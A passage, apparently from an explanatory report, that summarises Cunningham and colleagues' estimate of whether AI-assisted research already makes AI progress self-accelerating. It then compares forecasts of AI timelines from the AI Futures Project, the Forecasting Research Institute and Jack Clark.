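Here *a* is the return to research, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Efficiency and effort both roughly tripled each year in their data, so *a* is about 1. The factor *b* is the proportional increase in research effort from a model that scores one point higher on the ECI, and *c* is the number of points gained when algorithms become *e* times (about 2.7 times) as efficient. They estimate from past models that *c* is about 6.5. Progress would therefore sustain its own acceleration if *b* were greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8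 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make research at least 15% more productive to meet this condition.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain by assuming that AI gave engineers no clear benefit in February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, and using the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in 2026. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 4<sup>1/16</sup> is 1.09, so each point added about 9%. That is below the threshold, and the true figure is probably lower still. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated the gain, and faster staff do not speed up all of research. If the fourfold gain in staff output multiplied total research effort by only 1.6, as in the earlier calculation, each point added about 3%.

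However, the gain per point may have risen recently, which the average would not show. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The threshold is also uncertain. They cite a 2026 estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still triples each year, *a* becomes about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% a point, so the 9% estimate would exceed it. But if research effort has also grown faster, as OpenAI's 100-fold increase in computing for coding suggests, the threshold would be higher. The conclusion that AI progress does not yet sustain its own acceleration is therefore only a best guess, as they emphasise.

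Better algorithms may also need more computing before they bring any benefit. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model's ability is

min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *T* is the computing used for training. Once *A* is greater than *T*, further improvements to the algorithms achieve nothing until *T* rises. Real algorithms are not this restrictive, but there is evidence that many past improvements helped large training runs more than small ones.

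Better models also earn money that companies can spend on more chips, data and staff. This spending can accelerate progress even if the research feedback is too weak to do so alone, but it works more slowly because it depends on factories and power stations.

Cunningham and colleagues think any self-sustaining acceleration is more likely to begin in work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. AI could then improve very quickly at those tasks but more slowly at choosing research questions and at most other jobs.

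### Why forecasts differ

Forecasters disagree about how soon such an acceleration could come. Cunningham and colleagues report a 2025 survey about effective computing, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the algorithms. Experts gave a median 20% chance that its growth would become three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028.

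The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, relies heavily on the trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead) gives a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months. Anthropic puts it at about four months, down from seven in earlier years, and says that Claude Opus 4.6 could manage 12-hour tasks in early 2026. At four months per doubling, AI would reach tasks that take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours, in mid-2028. At seven months, it would reach them in 2030.

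The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects general AI much later. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median year of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming general AI arrives before 2100. The panel used a more demanding definition, which requires AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI that could complete year-long programming projects in 2028 might still fall short of that standard in law, management or teaching.

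Extrapolating the trend assumes that the same methods will keep working on longer tasks, including those whose results nobody can quickly check. The experiments by Kirgis and colleagues are a reason to doubt this. But expert panels can be too cautious, and the institute itself thinks recent benchmark results show that its typical expert is underestimating progress by a wide margin.
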